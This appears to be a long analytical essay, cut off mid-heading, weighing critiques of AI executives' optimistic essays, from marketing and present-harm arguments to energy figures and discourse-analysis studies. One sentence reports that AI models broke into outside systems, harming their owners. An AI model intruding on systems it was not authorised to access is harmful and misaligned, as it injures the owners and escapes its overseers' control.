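The media scholar David Karpf called Altman's approach "textbook Silicon Valley mythmaking" in a passage quoted by the blogger ayjay (2024). He traced the same story through the dot-com boom, nanotechnology and cryptocurrency. Each time, entrepreneurs said that they had solved the hard problems and that the market would take care of the rest. Karpf had also found familiar rhetoric in Altman's 2021 essay, which came out more than a year before ChatGPT. This suggests that Altman did not invent his optimism for the 2024 funding round. A person can repeat a myth sincerely, and whether this one is a myth depends on how the promises turn out.

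The marketing reading is also hard to disprove. Kahn called *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's long warning, "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy and call to action. He noted that Amodei often mentions the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which sets it apart from competitors, and that businesses like the reliability that Anthropic's safety work brings. He added that Amodei was not being insincere. But if hopeful essays and warnings are both marketing, the label does not explain why an author chose one over the other.

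The marketing explanation accounts for more when the companies have different customers. Anthropic sells largely to businesses, which may find a cautious supplier reassuring, and Amodei opens even his hopeful essay with the risks. Meta earns its money from advertisers who want to reach ordinary people, and Zuckerberg leaves safety until nearly the end of his essay. But three or four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Amodei was already talking about risk before Anthropic made most of its sales.

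The marketing reading is most convincing as an explanation of what the essays leave out. In 2021, for example, Altman proposed taxing companies and land, but he doesn't mention the proposal in his three essays of 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI was asking investors for billions. He may have been equally sincere both times. Someone who is raising money and believes what he writes can leave out a tax on investors' returns, or the fact that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, without writing anything false.

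## The case that the essays pass over harms happening now

Other critics object mainly to what the essays leave out about the present. Many of them work in AI ethics and study current harms from systems such as policing software that singles out certain neighbourhoods or devices that time warehouse workers' breaks. They argue that talk of salvation and talk of extinction both draw attention to systems that nobody has built yet, and away from the systems that companies already sell and the people who should answer for them.

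### How the future displaces the present

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, made this case at length in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. He describes harms that don't require superintelligence. In Amazon warehouses, he writes, handheld devices set workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind. He also describes content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at child abuse and sexual violence all day so that AI systems can learn to filter it. Border agencies use software to judge from asylum seekers' voices and expressions whether to believe them.

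O'Sullivan thinks promises and warnings about the future make such harms look small. If a company is racing to save humanity, some damage along the way seems acceptable. If all work will soon disappear, there seems to be little point in reorganising a warehouse. When people complain about AI's energy use, companies reply that AI may solve climate change. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Guardian in 2025 that the benefits for the climate alone would "far outweigh the energy costs". O'Sullivan adds that the warnings make the companies look indispensable.

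Three other works from 2025 make related arguments. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con*, argue that AI's promoters and the people who fear it both exaggerate what the machines can do. That premise looks weaker now that the systems have improved, but capable software can still be unfair to workers. Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI*, compares OpenAI to a colonial empire and reports on Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* that belief in AGI helps companies dismiss objections to the ways AI harms people today.

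The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) criticises philosophers who rank risks by multiplying the size of a possible loss by its probability. By that method, if a trillion people could live in the future, a policy that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million would count as saving a million lives, more than almost any rule about policing software could save. The numbers in this example are invented, but Loi and colleagues think the real ones are little better, because they come from experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened.

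Loi and colleagues also suspect that such calculations favour dangers that are easy to model. They think violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and that weak democracies could fail to cooperate when a catastrophe threatens. They find this path to disaster about as plausible as misaligned AI, but say it gets far less attention from people who worry about the distant future.

### Criticism of the essays themselves

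Very little of this criticism mentions the abundance essays. O'Sullivan names none of them, though he quotes the opening line of *Three Observations*, on OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. He senses behind it a belief, which is not stated in the line, that only OpenAI is responsible enough to build AGI.

Loi and colleagues cite Altman's *Three Observations* in a note as evidence that industry leaders treat AGI as inevitable. This is partly fair, because Altman presents steady gains from spending almost as a law of nature. But he also writes there that more equality "does not seem technologically determined" and may need new ideas. Loi and colleagues' objection to calculations about distant generations does not apply to Altman, Amodei or Zuckerberg, who make none.

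The essays never use the word "extinction", so the complaint about extinction does not fit them well either. The complaint about salvation fits much better. Axios read *The Intelligence Age* as predicting enough prosperity to eliminate humanity's social and political problems, which is the kind of belief O'Sullivan attacks.

The newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective criticised the essay's closing passage. It mocked Altman for supposing that lamplighters would have been happy to watch their trade die out if they could have seen the glorious future, and added that "the rest of us are mere lamplighters". It also accused him of calling the lamplighter's job a waste of time. This misreads Altman, who wrote that people a few centuries ago would have thought this of many jobs today. But the stronger point still holds, because Altman compares the lamplighter's world with one a century later and skips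 the years in which lamplighters had to find other work.

### What the essays say about present harms

The table lists what Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg wrote about six subjects that matter to these critics.

| Subject | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Altman's three essays | *Personal Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | AI may raise pay at first, but the economy will eventually need a new design | Labour markets will change; capital may gain too much power over labour; "whole classes of jobs" will go | Rivals want to automate all valuable work |
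| Bias | AI could discriminate in courts, or make them fairer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Surveillance | A tool for dictators | A tool for authoritarian governments | Glasses that see and hear what the wearer does, as a benefit |
| Energy | AI will improve clean energy; nothing on what data centres use | AI needs much more of it; 0.34 watt-hours per query | "Massive infrastructure", with no figure |
| Water | Nothing | 0.000085 gallons per query | Nothing |
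| Poor countries | Most of a chapter | Perhaps a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth | Nothing specific |

All three essays discuss work, but mainly people who might lose their jobs. None mentions people whose jobs AI has already made worse, or the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies.

Altman became more direct about jobs over time. At the end of *The Intelligence Age*, he expected most jobs to change slowly. Siegler agreed but disliked the ending, which he thought Altman had included to calm politicians whose voters feared for their jobs. Five months later, Altman warned that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might require early intervention. By June 2025 he predicted "very hard parts", though he quickly added that the world would be getting much richer. Fortune (2026) quoted him saying more bluntly that "the next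 few years are going to be a painful adjustment".

In a September 2025 paper, OpenAI (2025) offered reassurance about jobs by citing research that most Americans now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is good evidence that economies create new kinds of work, but it does not show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones, or how long they waited.

Altman's worry about capital and labour also shows that not all critics of extinction talk focus on present harms. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed political and economic dangers. But the danger he explores, that AGI could concentrate the world economy in very few hands and break democratic institutions, is also in the future, and he considers it unlikely.

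Altman does name one harm that people already suffer, from social media feeds, but he uses it only as an illustration, and the best-known feeds belong to other companies. O'Sullivan also complains about the feeds, and links them to anxiety, depression and eating disorders. Zuckerberg, whose company runs two of the best-known feeds, does not mention them. He also does not discuss privacy in his letter for Meta, even though glasses that record what their wearer sees would also record people who never agreed to be recorded.

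### Amodei on poverty, bias and refusal

Amodei goes into much more detail about inequality than the others. He compares income per person in sub-Saharan Africa, about $2,000 a year, with about $75,000 in the United States, and says it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched only countries that are already rich. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. The obstacles he names include corruption, which worsens poverty and is worsened by it, and automation, which could make it harder for countries that have not yet industrialised to develop.

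Amodei does write about poor countries, but he presents their people almost entirely as future recipients of medicine and growth. The moderators O'Sullivan describes live in some of these countries and already work for the industry, and Amodei does not ask what companies owe them.

His passage on bias also moves from the present to the future. Amodei says that worries about AI discriminating in courts "are important and need to be defended against". He then turns to how AI could make the law more impartial. Judges interpret vague phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment" inconsistently. An AI system could apply the same judgement every time, and researchers could look inside it for hidden biases, which they cannot do with a judge. Amodei wants such a system to assist judges, not replace them.

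Consistency helps only if the system's judgement is fair. If every court used a prejudiced system, it would harm people everywhere in the same way, not just those in one prejudiced judge's courtroom. Researchers might find the flaw more easily, as Amodei hopes, but someone would still have to look for it and publish it, and someone would need the authority to withdraw the system. O'Sullivan objects to "technical fixes for political problems" for this reason. Amodei's suggestion that AI could help people claim every public benefit they are entitled to is easier to defend, because it gives the individual more power against an institution.

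Amodei's essay differs most from the ethics critique in how it treats people who refuse AI. He worries that some people may reject its benefits, as opponents of vaccines reject vaccination, and calls this the "opt-out problem". He fears a vicious circle in which the people least able to make good decisions refuse the tools that would help them decide better, and end up as a "dystopian underclass". He rejects coercion and hopes that better public understanding of science will help, perhaps with AI teaching it.

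The comparison works best for medicine, where someone who refuses a safe and effective treatment may simply be misinformed, but it doesn't fit many of O'Sullivan's examples well. A warehouse worker who objects to a device that times her breaks may understand it perfectly well, and she usually cannot opt out without losing her job. Amodei is reassured that individuals tend to adopt new technology in the end, and says that the technologies people do hold back, such as nuclear power, are usually matters of collective political choice. O'Sullivan wants more of those collective choices, and proposes citizens' assemblies with real authority over whether a city uses facial recognition or predictive policing.

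### Altman's figures for energy and water

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman says that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, which an oven uses in a little over a second, and 0.000085 gallons of water, or about a fifteenth of a teaspoon. These figures, which he gives in parentheses, are the only ones for AI's environmental impact in the five essays in the table.

Judging by these figures, nobody needs to feel guilty about asking ChatGPT a question. A billion queries would use 340 megawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 11,000 to 12,000 American homes use in a day, and 85,000 gallons of water. That is modest for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

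But Altman does not explain how OpenAI arrived at either number. He does not say which models he included, what counts as a query, or whether long reasoning tasks and image generation are part of the average. He also leaves several larger questions open:

- **Training.** Companies use a great deal of electricity to train a model before anyone asks it anything.
- **Idle machines and cooling.** A data centre needs power for chips that are waiting for work and for the equipment that keeps them cool.
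- **Water used elsewhere.** Many power stations use water to produce the electricity, and chip factories use it too.

Google researchers published a more careful measurement in August 2025, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 millilitres of water, slightly below Altman's 0.32 millilitres. The active AI chips accounted for 0.10 watt-hours, and other processors, idle machines and data centre overheads accounted for the rest. The researchers left out training, and they counted the water used to cool data centres but not the water used by power stations. The median is also a poor guide to heavy users' consumption, because a small number of very long tasks can use a lot of energy without changing it.

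In its July 2025 life-cycle study, the French company Mistral counted water use more broadly and found that one answer of about a page used 45 millilitres, roughly 140 times Altman's figure. The two companies run different models, but much of the gap probably comes from what each counted. Altman's energy figure looks plausible for an ordinary text query, but his water figure is probably right only for water used at the data centre itself.

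The critics' main objection is about total consumption and where the harm falls, which even an accurate figure per query would not address. Altman writes in *Three Observations* that lower prices "lead to much more use", so total consumption can rise even as queries become more efficient. An AI agent that works for hours also uses far more than a single query. Nor does an average show who lives next to the data centre. O'Sullivan reports that Elon Musk's AI company releases 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, along with pollutants such as formaldehyde, into the air of Boxtown, a largely Black, working-class part of Memphis.

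### A study of OpenAI's language about risk

*Catastrophic Yet Beneficial* (Molina Avila, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examined whether OpenAI plays down present harms. Molina Avila studied Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, two interviews from the same year and the safety pages on OpenAI's website as of June 2024. All of this material predates the abundance essays.

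Molina Avila used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language supports or hides power. The analysis looked at how OpenAI named and described things, what arguments it used, whose perspective it spoke from, and whether it strengthened or softened its claims. Molina Avila found that OpenAI paired enormous benefits with enormous dangers, described AI's progress as inevitable, and spread responsibility across users and society. Altman, for example, told the Senate that companies "bear a lot of responsibility" but that "tool users do as well". Molina Avila concluded that OpenAI emphasised future existential threats and downplayed bias, disinformation and damage to people's livelihoods, which could lead governments to regulate the wrong things first.

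The close reading is persuasive about shared responsibility, and Altman's "we" in *The Gentle Singularity* works similarly. The evidence about the balance between future scenarios and present harms is weaker. Molina Avila found the interviews by searching for "OpenAI on risks" and analysed only the parts of the hearing that fitted the theme. The published list of codes (labels used to sort passages) includes one for future scenarios, with 54 passages, but none for present harms, so readers cannot compare the two. Molina Avila acknowledges that another analyst might reach different conclusions from the same texts. The study did not measure what audiences believed afterwards.

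Altman's later essays offer a rough check on the idea that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of present harms. In 2023, OpenAI's website warned that superintelligence could lead to "human extinction". Altman dropped such language from his essays, but he replaced it mostly with benefits rather than discussion of bias or the workers who label data. At least in his case, warnings of extinction do not explain why present harms were left out.

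### Whether one danger crowds out another

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

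This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that frightened readers forget about bias. It is weaker evidence about the essays, because reading a few headlines is different from reading a long essay about a better future. It also doesn't show what happens in governments and foundations, where money and staff are limited. Loi and colleagues point out that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to alignment-focused AI safety research. That money could not also fund research on discrimination, though nobody knows whether the foundation would have spent it that way.

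O'Sullivan's evidence from policy is mixed. He says President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its strongest obligations on the largest models, but he concedes that it also covered civil rights, labour and discrimination. President Trump had revoked the order almost eleven months before O'Sullivan's essay appeared. O'Sullivan also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms and also has a section on the risks of very capable models.

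Some critics accept that the two concerns can coexist. Molina Avila writes that both are necessary. Loi and colleagues agree that work on near-term accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they think this stops being possible once one side gives extinction almost unlimited weight. Someone who worries about extinction without relying on that weighting, as Tegmark does when he argues from the race with China, can avoid their objection.

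The two groups also want some of the same rules. O'Sullivan suggests that developers might have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Tegmark asks for much the same because he fears losing control of AGI. By 2026, the two groups' concerns had become harder to separate. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, the owners suffered a present harm from the kind of failure that people who fear extinction had warned about.

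## The case that the essays claim authority over the future

O'Sullivan thought that talk of superintelligence makes AI companies look indispensable. Two academic studies examined how technology leaders write about the future and whether their wording helps them determine what everyone else thinks is possible. Both used critical discourse analysis, the method Molina Avila applied to OpenAI's statements about risk.

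*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and concludes that they work in the same way. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) scores the same two essays along with twelve other texts and finds them quite different. If Barkett is right, running a leading AI company pushes people to write such essays, and asking executives to choose their words more carefully would achieve little. Altman and Amodei had more choice in what they wrote if their essays really differ.

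### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Barkett's main idea, the sociotechnical imaginary, comes from science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture of a good future that people expect science and technology to bring about, and that institutions keep alive by acting on it in public. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009, in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Nerlich (2015) explains that they were writing about national projects. Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, in *Shaping the future*, describe how Jasanoff redefined imaginaries in 2015 as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Barkett uses this later wording but credits it to the 2009 article.

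One of Barkett's examples of a state's imaginary is Atoms for Peace, the American nuclear programme that Amodei used as a model for sharing AI's benefits. Americans could vote out a government whose nuclear plans they disliked, but they have no such vote on OpenAI or Anthropic. Barkett worries that these companies now do the same job as the state without answering to the public.

Barkett accepts that the essays may also keep valuations high and regulators calm, but he thinks the marketing explanation is incomplete because it treats the author only as a businessman with something to sell. In his view, writing the essay helps turn the businessman into an "authorized steward of humanity's technological future", whom journalists and officials then consult about what should happen. Requiring the author to disclose his shares would not change that.

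Two posts on personal websites are a doubtful example of an imaginary, since the definition requires many people to hold the vision and institutions to sustain it. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society warns that good concepts "cannot be applied indiscriminately". Barkett concedes the point by calling the essays an "imaginary-in-formation". He claims only that Altman and Amodei wrote them in a way that invites people to adopt the vision.

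### Barkett's four moves

Barkett finds four rhetorical moves in both essays. The quotations in the table are among those he uses.

| Move | *The Intelligence Age* | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
|---|---|---|
| Disowning the prophet's role while playing it | "It will not be an entirely positive story" | Other leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation" |
| Presenting AI's arrival as the course of history | "Technology brought us from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age" | "This is where humanity was already headed" |
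| Admitting risks in a way that changes nothing | "Most jobs will change more slowly than most people think" | A "perhaps absurd-sounding" idea, which Amodei then entertains |
| Making the company seem indispensable without promoting it | AI should go "into the hands of as many people as possible" | A passing mention of "collaborations with Anthropic" |

Amodei is a good example of the prophet move, since he objects to leaders who sound like prophets and then predicts the end of most disease. Barkett doesn't accuse him of bad faith, but thinks the objection makes the predictions more persuasive, because readers take Amodei for someone who has seen through the hype. To tell this move from ordinary caution, Barkett asks whether the opening narrows the author's later claims, introduces real alternatives or still affects the rest of the essay. He thinks Amodei's opening does none of these. Barkett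 also quotes Amodei as calling the prophets' way of thinking "quasi-religious". The essay doesn't use that word, but its warning against seeing practical goals in "essentially religious terms" means much the same.

Altman's essay fits this pattern less well. Barkett says that both essays open by disowning prophecy, but the passage he quotes from Altman comes about two thirds of the way through and only admits risks. He also calls it Altman's only concession to risk, although the passages that Siegler reproduced include a warning about wars and another about "downsides". Altman's next paragraph would have been a better example. In it, he says that nobody can do the future justice by writing about it now, and then predicts that people will fix the climate, establish a space colony and discover "all of physics".

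**The course of history.** Barkett reads Altman's list of ages as presenting the decisions of particular companies and investors as the next stage of a process that began thousands of years ago. He makes a similar point about Altman's three-word summary, "deep learning worked", which sounds as if nobody had to make it work. But Altman follows this with a 15-word version, also in Siegler's excerpts, which includes the human decision Barkett finds missing: "and we dedicated increasing resources to it".

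Barkett overlooks his best evidence from Amodei, who writes near the beginning of his essay that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)". He relies instead on the ending, where Amodei says that ordinary intuitions about fairness lead towards democracy, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett concludes that anyone who opposes AI will seem morally mistaken. Yet a few paragraphs earlier Amodei says his vision embodies "political choices that not everyone will agree with".

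Altman and Amodei both treat the arrival of very capable AI as almost settled. Altman writes that superintelligence may take longer than he thinks, "but I'm confident we'll get there". Neither treats a good outcome as settled, since Altman makes it depend on chips and energy, and Amodei on a long political struggle. Barkett doesn't distinguish the claim that very capable AI will arrive from the claim that the outcome will be good, but he is right that neither essay considers whether people might choose to develop AI more slowly.

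Barkett argues that in both essays the author names a real constraint, explains why people will overcome it, and keeps his optimistic forecast. He grants that Amodei's list of limits on what intelligence can do is a genuine attempt to set bounds. But he thinks the list mainly makes the forecasts look carefully reasoned, when Amodei had assumed them from the start.

Barkett's main example doesn't support this claim. He quotes Amodei as open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but cuts the sentence off before Amodei adds that he is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". Barkett's ellipsis also removes the reason, which is that experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others. So the limits do narrow the forecast. Barkett also attributes the phrase "maybe 1000x" to Amodei, who never uses it, and 1,000 years of progress in 5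 to 10 would be 100 to 200 times the normal speed.

The charge fits Altman better. His two sentences on high-stakes challenges do not make any later prediction smaller or less certain, and the rest of the essay would still make sense without them.

Barkett thinks both authors make their companies seem necessary by not mentioning revenue or investors, naming no alternatives, and using a "we" that can mean either the company or humanity. He says Anthropic appears only twice in Amodei's essay, but it appears four times: twice in the introduction, once in the chapter on governance and once in the thanks. The miscount does little harm to his argument, because four mentions in 14,700 words is still very few.

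His claim that neither essay mentions competitors is a bigger problem, because Amodei praises two systems from Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main rivals. They are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProteo, which designs new ones. Amodei calls these achievements "perhaps the most powerful existing example" of AI transforming biology, and he dedicates the essay to the 2024 Nobel laureates in chemistry, who include AlphaFold's creators. A reader convinced by the essay that AI will cure cancer might reasonably expect Google to develop the cure.

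The essays make a stronger case for the AI industry as a whole than for either company. In his chapter on poverty, Amodei suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might help poor countries grow faster. He then asks how governments in poor countries might come to use such systems without losing their right to decide for themselves. He expects some governments to be sceptical, but he treats this mainly as a problem of persuasion. Barkett does not cite the passage, but it illustrates his complaint that these essays present the world's poor as beneficiaries with no part in deciding what AI should be for.

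### Pérez-Urbina's two scores

Pérez-Urbina studied a broader belief, which he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine. It is an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve complicated social problems, and it has four parts:

- **Tech goggles.** People see a social problem mainly as a technical one, for example by reducing fairness to a number.
- **Solutionism.** They look for a single fix and want to apply it quickly and widely.
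- **Techno-chauvinism.** They assume that a technical answer is better than any other kind.
- **Cult of technology.** They have an almost religious faith in what technology can do.

He began with 19 people who run or finance leading AI companies and gathered 32 of their articles, blog posts and book chapters in March 2025. He then kept two texts from each of the seven people who had written most and most often: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Suleyman, Google's Sundar Pichai, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The collection includes *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* but predates *The Gentle Singularity* and Zuckerberg's letter.

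Pérez-Urbina labelled the texts sentence by sentence. His example of a sentence that earns two labels is "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind", which presents technology as the driver of progress and also promises a utopia. He turned the labels into two scores. Adherence is the points for the doctrine minus the points against it. Balance is the smaller of those two numbers divided by their sum, so it runs from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. He works through an imaginary text of 2,000 words:

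1. Six sentences present technology as the driver of progress, and four put too much weight on efficiency. Per 1,000 words, that makes three and two.
2. The first label counts double because it is central to the doctrine, and the second counts once. The total is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.
3. The author's replies to concerns about AI add 2 more points for the doctrine, perhaps because he dismisses some of them. The text now has 10 points in favour.
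4. Sentences that contradict the doctrine earn 1 point against it. Replies that weaken it, such as admitting a risk or proposing a law, earn 4. The text has 5 points against.
5. Adherence is 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5 ÷ (10 + 5) = 0.33.

A text with 5 points for the doctrine and none against would also have an adherence of 5, but its balance would be 0. Balance therefore distinguishes an author who raises objections to his own case from one who only makes the case for technology.

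Pérez-Urbina set the weights by his own judgement, and they affect the scores greatly. If both labels in step 2 counted once, the total there would be 5 instead of 8, and adherence would drop from 5 to 2. He reports no second coder, so nobody knows whether another person would have labelled the same sentences the same way. He calls the scores heuristics to guide closer reading, not objective measures of what anyone believes.

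The adherence scores are also a poor measure of how seriously an author takes catastrophic risk. Proposing a technical solution to a concern earns double points for the doctrine, while proposing a non-technical one earns double points against it. A writer who responded to the danger of misaligned AI by asking for more alignment research would probably raise his score, while asking for a new regulator would lower it. Both could be sensible, and someone very worried about extinction might well ask for both.

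### How the two essays scored

The average text supported the doctrine moderately and gave little space to opposing views, but the scores varied widely. The four texts that Pérez-Urbina found most favourable to the doctrine were *The Intelligence Age*, Andreessen's manifesto, an essay by Khosla and a 2025 post by Pichai. He charts the individual scores but does not print the numbers.

Pérez-Urbina put *Machines of Loving Grace* in a category he calls "benign techno-optimism", together with a 2024 article by Suleyman on containing AI. These texts contain plenty of utopian hope and faith in technology's power, but their authors deny that technology brings progress by itself, and they propose remedies that are not mainly technical. In Pérez-Urbina's view, followers of the doctrine expect technology to drive progress while society adapts, whereas benign optimists expect society to direct technology.

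Ten of the 14 texts combine a utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Pérez-Urbina thinks the combination helps to justify huge investment and makes calls for caution look like opposition to progress. But his scheme uses one label for both "main" and "inevitable". Someone can believe that vaccines did more than anything else to reduce child deaths without believing that their invention was inevitable. The figure is therefore better evidence of how common it is to credit technology with progress than of how many of the authors consider AI inevitable.

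Pérez-Urbina's finding about risk resembles Barkett's. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author admits a risk, then manages, excuses or solves it in a way that supports the doctrine. The exception is Andreessen's manifesto, which admits no risks. Pérez-Urbina considers this pattern especially insidious when the author's answer is more technology, because readers come to see that as the natural response. But the 13 include the most cautious texts in the collection, so the pattern cannot show whether a particular author mentioned a risk as a token gesture or meant to act on it.

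### How the texts changed over time

Pérez-Urbina also looked for changes between 2017 and 2025. Adherence rose between the earlier and later texts of five of the seven authors, and four of those five also became less balanced. Pichai went from a balanced and slightly sceptical article in 2020 to a one-sided, strongly favourable post in 2025. Khosla made a similar move between 2017 and 2024, and Altman did so within two months, between a moderately favourable newspaper article in July 2024 and *The Intelligence Age* in September. Only Suleyman moved in the opposite direction, after the launch of ChatGPT.

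Pérez-Urbina attributes the general rise to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition, rivalry with China and a reaction against the safety warnings of early 2023. These are plausible causes, but two texts per author are not enough to establish a trend. If each author's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of the seven would rise about 23% of the time. He also takes it as a sign of polarisation that the most extreme scores in both directions date from late 2023 onwards. But only four of the 14 texts are older than ChatGPT, so most of the extremes would probably have come after it even without polarisation.

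The authors also wrote for different occasions. Amodei prepared his earlier text, a set of remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, for a government summit on AI safety in November 2023. It scored more strongly against the doctrine than almost anything else in the collection. His later text is an essay about AI's benefits. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect audience and purpose rather than a change of mind.

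### Whether the likeness is structural

Pérez-Urbina and Barkett agree that *Machines of Loving Grace* is full of qualifications but disagree about whether these matter. Pérez-Urbina takes them into account and so places Amodei far from Altman. Barkett sees the same contrast, calling Altman a prophet and Amodei a scientist, but treats it as a difference of style. Pérez-Urbina leaves some room for that view, because he suspects that benign techno-optimism could act as a "strategic shield" that protects the industry from more radical criticism.

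The texts support Pérez-Urbina's reading better than Barkett's. The limits Amodei describes reduce his forecasts, and his doubts about democracy lead him to recommend a policy, so a reader who ignored these qualifications would misunderstand the essay. The two authors are still alike, but less than Barkett claims. Both assume that companies will build very capable AI, and both describe what it will do for people who had no say in the matter.

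Barkett goes further and calls the likeness structural. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic compete and have good reasons to sound different, so if their leaders still write alike, something about their position must be pushing them to. In his introduction he says the shared vision "is not a strategic communication choice". Elsewhere he says it is "not only" a choice, which is easier to defend.

Two essays are not enough evidence for the stronger claim. Barkett chose two hopeful essays by company heads, and any two such essays would describe a bright future and spend less time on the dangers. He limits his conclusion to companies with advanced technology, a strong emphasis on safety, an interest in policy and a belief that civilisation is at stake. He says only these two companies fit that description and considers this a strength because it narrows the claim, but it also leaves him with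 nothing to compare them with.

Most of the relevant cases count against Barkett. If the position compelled its holders to write utopian essays, someone who stayed in it should keep writing them. Amodei held the same job when he gave his cautious remarks in 2023 and when he published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Kahn recommended that essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, so even the strengths he saw in it were not utopian. In September 2026 Amodei asked companies to slow down, an option that Barkett had found missing from the earlier essays. Barkett could reply that he meant only hopeful essays for the general public, but then his finding would be mostly about that genre.

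People in other positions also write this way. Ten of Pérez-Urbina's 14 texts combine utopia with technological progress. Altman and Amodei wrote only four of the 14, so other people, including investors who run no AI laboratory, must have written at least six of the ten. The belief that AI is bound to arrive is much older than OpenAI or Anthropic. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) traces it through the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea that AI would inevitably surpass humans. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) finds strong claims of inevitable change in Suleyman's 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, which also deals at length with AI's risks.

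A shared culture could explain much of the likeness. Altman and Amodei have known each other for years, and Amodei commented on drafts of Altman's 2015 posts about superintelligence. Barkett allows that imitation and market pressure may have contributed, but he cannot measure how much. The concept he uses, the sociotechnical imaginary, does not settle the matter either, because it involves both people's circumstances and their choices. It "straddles the line between structure and agency", according to *Methodological Pointers* from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society. Comparing the visions of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as Barkett himself proposes, would be a better test.

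### Whether readers stop imagining alternatives

Barkett's most serious charge is that the essays close off other futures. He argues that people who see AI's arrival as simply the next stage of history will not ask whether somebody else should govern it or whether it should come more slowly. This is a claim about the essays' effect on readers, which neither Barkett nor Pérez-Urbina measured. Both acknowledge this and call for research on how audiences respond.

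A survey of American adults gives some reason to doubt the charge. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that organised the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in advanced AI development, found that very few respondents thought AI would never match or exceed human experts. Half expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, but nearly three quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. The group has a clear interest in that result, and the survey did not ask who had read the essays. Still, it suggests that people can expect a technology to arrive and want to change how it is developed.

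Experts and lobbyists have not settled on one vision either. *The Stories We Govern By* summarises a 2023 study of 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act. The study found conflicting ideas about what AI is and how far the law should guide it. Those responses predate the essays, so they show only that Altman and Amodei joined an existing argument.

An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang comes closer to testing how claims of inevitability affect readers. They showed people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive on dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely changed their support for government help such as retraining, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). A forecast is much shorter than an essay and offers no utopia, but the result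 is little evidence that a confident date alone changes what people want from their governments.

Even if readers can still imagine alternatives, they may have no way to act on them. Barkett wants public forums where AI companies would have to present their interests as interests, open to challenge like anyone else's, and where people would discuss the next steps in AI as choices. He doubts that calls for humility would work, because Amodei has already been humble in print. He does not say who should sit in the forums or what powers the forums should have. The usual methods for consulting the public about a technology require someone to explain its harms and benefits in advance, and he points out that even the developers of the most advanced AI cannot do this.

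## Does a company chief's stake make the promises less believable?

Barkett's forums, where companies would have to openly acknowledge their own interests, would help only if readers do not already take those interests into account. The five readings of the essays differ on whether readers do this. People who find the essays falsely reassuring, or who see a claim to authority in them, assume that readers believe what the head of an AI company writes. People who call the essays marketing think readers should be more suspicious, and some think readers already are.

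### Not knowing the truth and not telling it

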